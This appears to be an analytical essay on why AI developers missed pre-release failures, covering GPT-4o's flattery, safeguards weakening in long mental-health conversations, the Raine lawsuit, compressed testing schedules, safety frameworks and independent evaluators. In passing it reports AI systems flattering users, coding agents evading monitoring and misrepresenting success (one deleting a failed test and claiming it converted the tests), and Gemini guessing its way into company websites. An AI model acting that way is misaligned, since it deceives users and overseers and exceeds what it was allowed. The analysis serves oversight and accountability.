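These arguments explain some failures better than others. The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough for OpenAI to recognize it within two days, so it wasn't a one-in-100,000 event. Real users had also tried the model in the A/B test before launch. OpenAI missed the problem then because it was measuring whether they liked the replies. The arguments are stronger for long conversations about mental health, because some harms develop over weeks and are expensive to simulate. But OpenAI published results for difficult long conversations soon after its August statement, which suggests it could have run at least some of those tests earlier.

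If some failures appear only in use, a developer's monitoring after release becomes part of its testing. OpenAI noticed the flattery over a weekend, partly because many people were using the model and complaining. Anthropic took 72 days to find one tip in an automated task that nobody was watching closely. A system card published on release day can't report the results of this monitoring, but it could describe what the developer plans to monitor and how quickly it expects to respond.

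### Who explains, and which failures come to light

Companies decide which failures to explain and how much to say. OpenAI described its launch process step by step in May 2025 but listed no pre-release tests in its August statement, when the subject was far more sensitive. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organizations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing security flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, Google did not disclose that Gemini had guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

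Companies also have an interest in saying they missed a problem, because overlooking something subtle is less embarrassing than ignoring a clear warning. The admissions that count against a company are therefore probably the most reliable parts of its explanation. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by revealing that testers had doubts. By contrast, outsiders can't check Anthropic's assessment that its cases had minimal impact without seeing the full records. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

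Hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Suppose that 5% of updates turn out badly, and that expert testers feel something is off before 90% of the bad ones. If they feel the same way before half of the good updates, an update that makes them uneasy has only about a 9% chance of turning out badly. If they feel it before only 10% of the good updates, the chance is about 32%, and launching would be much harder to justify. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it did not say how often its testers had expressed similar doubts.

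The failures that reach the public aren't a representative sample either. Flattery was easy to recognize, and hundreds of millions of people were in a position to notice it. A journalist in San Francisco might never notice a model giving dangerous answers in Hausa, and the developer might never officially explain it. None of the three cases here involves a language other than English or a very long document, but that is weak evidence that failures under those conditions are rare, because fewer people would be likely to see and report them.

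Measuring a defined set of real sessions gives a better idea of how common a failure is than the police tip or the flattering update, which have no known denominator. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success about as often. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they don't represent all coding agents.

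## Evidence about deadlines, costs and choices

Developers rarely mention schedules or budgets when they explain a failure. Evidence about why a company left a condition untested comes mostly from former employees, press reports and lawsuits. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, and most of it is about how much time the company spent on testing, not which languages, conversation lengths or tools it tested.

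A company's own document from before a release is the strongest evidence, especially when it contains something unflattering to the company. A named former employee's account is the next strongest, because readers can check what job the person had and when. An unnamed source in a newspaper may have better information than either, but only the reporter can judge that. Complaints in lawsuits are weaker evidence than they look, because lawyers don't have to prove an allegation when they file it and often take it from newspapers.

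### Testing time at OpenAI

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported six months of safety work before the launch and worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards. It asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, but OpenAI launched without waiting.

OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 but still tested its safeguards mostly in English, as it acknowledged in footnote 27. A shortage of time therefore can't be the whole explanation for the limited testing in other languages.

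In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into about a week to meet a May 13 launch date. One unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

That week covered only the tests run by the team that looks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside testers had been probing GPT-4o since early March, but its system card doesn't show how many of their multi-turn conversations took place before the launch.

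In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Several outlets repeated the story, all relying on that article, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the short deadlines applied to outside groups as well as staff. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes a current tester, reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

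OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. The efficiency argument is reasonable for some tests, since a developer can run and grade thousands of short prompts in hours. It is less convincing for conditions that need people, such as a fluent Amharic speaker probing the model or a user talking to it for weeks. A shorter schedule would probably hurt those tests most, but the published accounts don't mention any language or conversation length that OpenAI dropped from its testing. They do include a claim by some OpenAI researchers that the company no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons.

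OpenAI also covered more conditions in some later tests, even as its testing time reportedly shrank. GPT-4o's outside testers were more international than GPT-4's, and most of them held multi-turn conversations.

Two named former employees have criticized OpenAI's safety work, as quoted in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* of August 2025. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control much more powerful future AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that there was "a lot more to do", according to the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). William Saunders, a former research engineer, described safety work done to meet shipping dates as "rushed and not very solid".

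Leike and Saunders were both well placed to judge OpenAI's priorities, but neither was discussing test conditions. Leike's complaint about computing power concerned research, not pre-release tests. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, so he could not have witnessed the final weeks before GPT-4o's launch.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August and amended their complaint in October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released GPT-4o without proper testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

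The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before a Google event, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, and compressed months of planned evaluation into one week. They cite only "reports" for the one-week claim, so the complaint doesn't corroborate the press account. They give no source for the claim that Altman personally overruled anyone. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they state that they have personal knowledge only of their own acts and allege everything else, including everything about OpenAI's testing, "upon information and belief".

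Repetition has made these claims look better supported than they are. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the allegation about the deadline two days after the Raines sued, and the plaintiffs in the Carrier case repeated it the following June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026) counts eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. But the state suits share long identical passages, and at least one of the private suits is about data collection.

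The Raines' most relevant allegation is that OpenAI had scored GPT-4o on single prompts, which they argue the GPT-5 card of August 2025 "suggests". GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on the newer multi-turn test. These figures are stronger evidence than most of the complaint because OpenAI published them itself.

OpenAI also made the newer test harder, so the drop of 26.5 points isn't purely an effect of longer conversations. If the 100% was really 99.5% before rounding, and every reply carried the same independent 0.5% risk of failure, it would take about 61 replies for 26.5% of conversations to contain a failure (1 − 0.995⁶¹ ≈ 0.26). OpenAI hasn't published the number of turns, but conversations that long seem unlikely in an automated test. Harder requests, or a risk that rises during the conversation, probably account for much of the drop.

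The Raines also claim that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely" with one-off prompts. That may be true of the scored tests, but the claim leaves out the testers who held multi-turn conversations.

In the amended complaint, the Raines added OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They argue that OpenAI either discovered the problem while testing GPT-4o and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the following months. The failure was unreported at launch if OpenAI found it in testing, but missed if OpenAI learned of it later and had no earlier warning. The Raines apparently don't know which is true.

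The Raines also call the explanation about long conversations a "distraction". They mainly allege that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules five days before it launched GPT-4o. The older guidelines required the model to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. The new ones required it to let users in distress feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". According to the Raines, ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If so, a single-turn test could have caught part of the problem, and policy was partly responsible for the failure.

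OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors dating from years before he used it. Neither a count of good responses nor a selection of bad ones gives a failure rate. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI had rushed the model to market "without full testing".

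OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the Raines quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. It does not describe how OpenAI tested the model. "Thorough" testing could mean thousands of single questions or hundreds of long conversations. The lawsuit could eventually show which kind OpenAI ran, because the Raines can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal test records.

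The table grades the main claims so far by their original source.

| Claim | Original source | Kind of evidence | Condition it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of safety work on GPT-4 | GPT-4 card | Company document | None |
| Safeguards tested mostly in English | GPT-4 card | Company document | Language |
| About a week for GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests | Washington Post | Unnamed employees | None |
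| Days instead of months for newer models | Financial Times | Eight unnamed people | None |
| Rushed work to meet shipping dates | Saunders | Named witness | None |
| GPT-4o scored 100% on one test and 73.5% on another | GPT-5 card, as quoted by the Raines | Company document | Number of turns |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | The Raines | Unproven allegation | None |
| GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing | OpenAI's answer in court | Filed denial | Not stated |

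The claims about deadlines don't mention test conditions, and none of the claims explains why the conditions were chosen. It is plausible that OpenAI skipped tests of long conversations because it was in a hurry, but that is an inference.

### What the rules require

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set requirements by risk domain, though they could also have required tests under particular conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. None of the risks METR lists is specific to a language, a number of conversation turns or a length of input.

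Seven of the frameworks commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities during tests. That is a good reason to give the model tools and good prompts, but a weak reason to test in Hausa, because a model usually performs best in English. A tester looking for the weakest safeguard should start with languages the model handles less well.

Tool use gets more attention under these frameworks because some of the risks depend on it. A developer can test whether a model understands virology with single questions in English, but generally has to give the model a terminal to test whether it can break into a network. This matches the system cards, which covered capability tests with tools from the beginning and published results on prompt injection much later.

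The European Union's code of practice requires companies to define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, and they may also consider a model's propensities. The code also requires elicitation to suit a model's expected use, and this requirement could arguably extend to the languages in which a company sells the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to list the languages a new model supports, but it doesn't require safety tests in those languages.

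The companies' own frameworks are a more likely explanation for the gaps in the earlier cards than the EU code of practice or California's SB 53. The first framework dates from September 2023, and several made release depend on capability test results. The code was published in July 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late to explain those gaps.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* comes close to giving a written reason for not testing a new condition. The Forum wrote that basic computer use or longer inputs "might not require additional testing" if they don't let an attacker do meaningfully more than existing methods already allow. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about computer use in October 2024.

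The Forum's advice covers tests for severe risks and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards. Within those limits it is sensible, because a longer input doesn't make a model better at virology. But a longer input may make the model easier to talk out of a refusal, and a company that applied the same reasoning to safeguards would overlook that. The document is undated but cites the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, so the Forum must have finished it in February 2025 or later, and it can't have shaped decisions about GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

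### What the tests cost

The Frontier Model Forum gave a more specific account of costs in its July 2026 brief on multilingual testing. It wrote that tests for advanced cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. It described several obstacles to changing this:

- Experts are scarce, because a test of virology in Thai needs both expertise in virology and native fluency in Thai.
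- Suitable technical material in other languages is hard to obtain and often lacks expert labels.
- Export controls limit who may see some of the test questions, and in which countries.
- Dangerous details could leak through translators, translation software or the platforms where people label data.
- Developers need to check an automated judge separately in each language before relying on it.

These are good reasons for gaps in capability tests on weapons and hacking, but weaker reasons for gaps in ordinary refusal tests. Testing whether a model will help with a romance scam in Hausa requires Hausa speakers, but not a virologist or an export license. In 2025, government institutes with far less money than the largest developers tested models in ten languages.

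The Forum said jailbreak tests should cover more languages than ordinary use would suggest, because an attacker can choose any language. This weakens low use as a reason for not testing a language. The Forum recommended full testing in priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little data. It also recommended reporting results by language instead of as a single score, which Anthropic had not done in the Claude 4 card.

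The Forum, an industry group, published the brief more than three years after GPT-4 and didn't attribute any company's past decisions to these obstacles. The brief explains what makes the tests hard, but it doesn't show what anyone considered at the time.

Testing every combination of conditions would be expensive. Suppose a developer wanted to cover ten languages, three conversation lengths, three input lengths, and use with and without tools. That makes 180 combinations. With 100 prompts in each of ten risk areas, the developer would need 180,000 test runs for each model.

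Changing one condition at a time would be much cheaper. A developer that started from short, single-turn English prompts without tools would need only 15 sets of conditions, or 15,000 runs. Anthropic sent Claude 4 tens of thousands of prompts in its main refusal test alone. Runs with long inputs or conversations cost more, and this approach would miss failures that appear only when two conditions combine, such as a long conversation in Swahili. But cost alone doesn't seem to explain why a large developer would run none of these tests.

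For some tests, limited resources are a better explanation. The Forum describes trials that simulate an attack, for example by comparing novices with and without a model's help, as extremely resource-intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model. A study of emotional reliance over several months would similarly need many participants and might not finish before the next release.

### Four explanations against the record

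One explanation is that developers expected safeguards to carry over from one condition to another. This fits GPT-4 well in the case of languages, because OpenAI stated this hope in footnote 27. The explanation is weaker for later models, because outside researchers and Meta had both reported evidence against such carryover by the time OpenAI published the GPT-4o card.

Developers make a similar assumption when they compare a new model with an old one. The Forum describes companies treating a new model as acceptable if it is less capable than one they already consider safe. This works reasonably well for capability but can fail for safeguards, because a weaker model may also refuse fewer harmful requests.

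Some gaps may also exist because companies hadn't yet sold their models for the use in question. This explanation fits computer use, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published some safeguard tests with their first computer-use products. It doesn't fit languages, because both companies were already selling worldwide. It only partly fits long conversations. OpenAI said deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, but ChatGPT was a conversational product from the start. The Raines also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations, partly by turning on its memory feature by default.

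A lack of valid measures is a reasonable explanation for gaps in testing for harms that build up over weeks, and in languages where automated judges make many errors. It is a poor explanation for gaps in testing on long inputs, because Meta and Google both described safeguard tests for them in 2024. Developers can also publish an imperfect measure with a warning, as Anthropic did with its first 15-turn results.

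Commercial pressure is the hardest explanation to test, because it was present at every release. It fits the reports about GPT-4o's launch and the shorter schedules of 2025. But pressure alone would reduce testing of every kind, rather than leave gaps in particular conditions. It explains the gaps better in combination with the safety frameworks. If time is short, staff will probably finish the tests that decide whether they may release the model, and leave tests of refusals in Hausa or 50-turn conversations until later. That would produce roughly the pattern in the cards, although I know of no document or witness that describes a company making this choice.

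Altman has given a different reason for leaving some things until after release. At a TED event in April 2025, he said developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". A company that believes this may deliberately leave some failures to be found after release, even if it has plenty of time and money. The argument is weakest for people in a mental health crisis, for whom the stakes were already high.

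### What outside evaluators can now see

Public documents can't settle most of these questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Developers who give outsiders private access can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues proposed audits in which independent experts could examine governance records, interview staff and see how a company divides its computing power. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out external assessments and so have an interest in wider access.

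All three organizations gained more access later that year. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

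METR's staff at Anthropic are probably best placed to find unreported tests. With access like an employee's, they could presumably look up internal results and ask the people who ran the tests. At OpenAI, what an assessor can see depends more on the scope of each agreement, so one studying whether agents sabotage their work might never see refusal rates by language. Unpublished test results are also confidential almost by definition, so OpenAI might be able to redact the ones an outsider would want to know about.

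Neither company described its arrangement as a review of models from 2023 to 2025, and the records may be incomplete by now. For new models, an evaluator could ask the company for a list of every safety test it ran, including each test's language, number of turns, input length and tools, and compare that list with the system card. The company could publish such a list without revealing any test questions.
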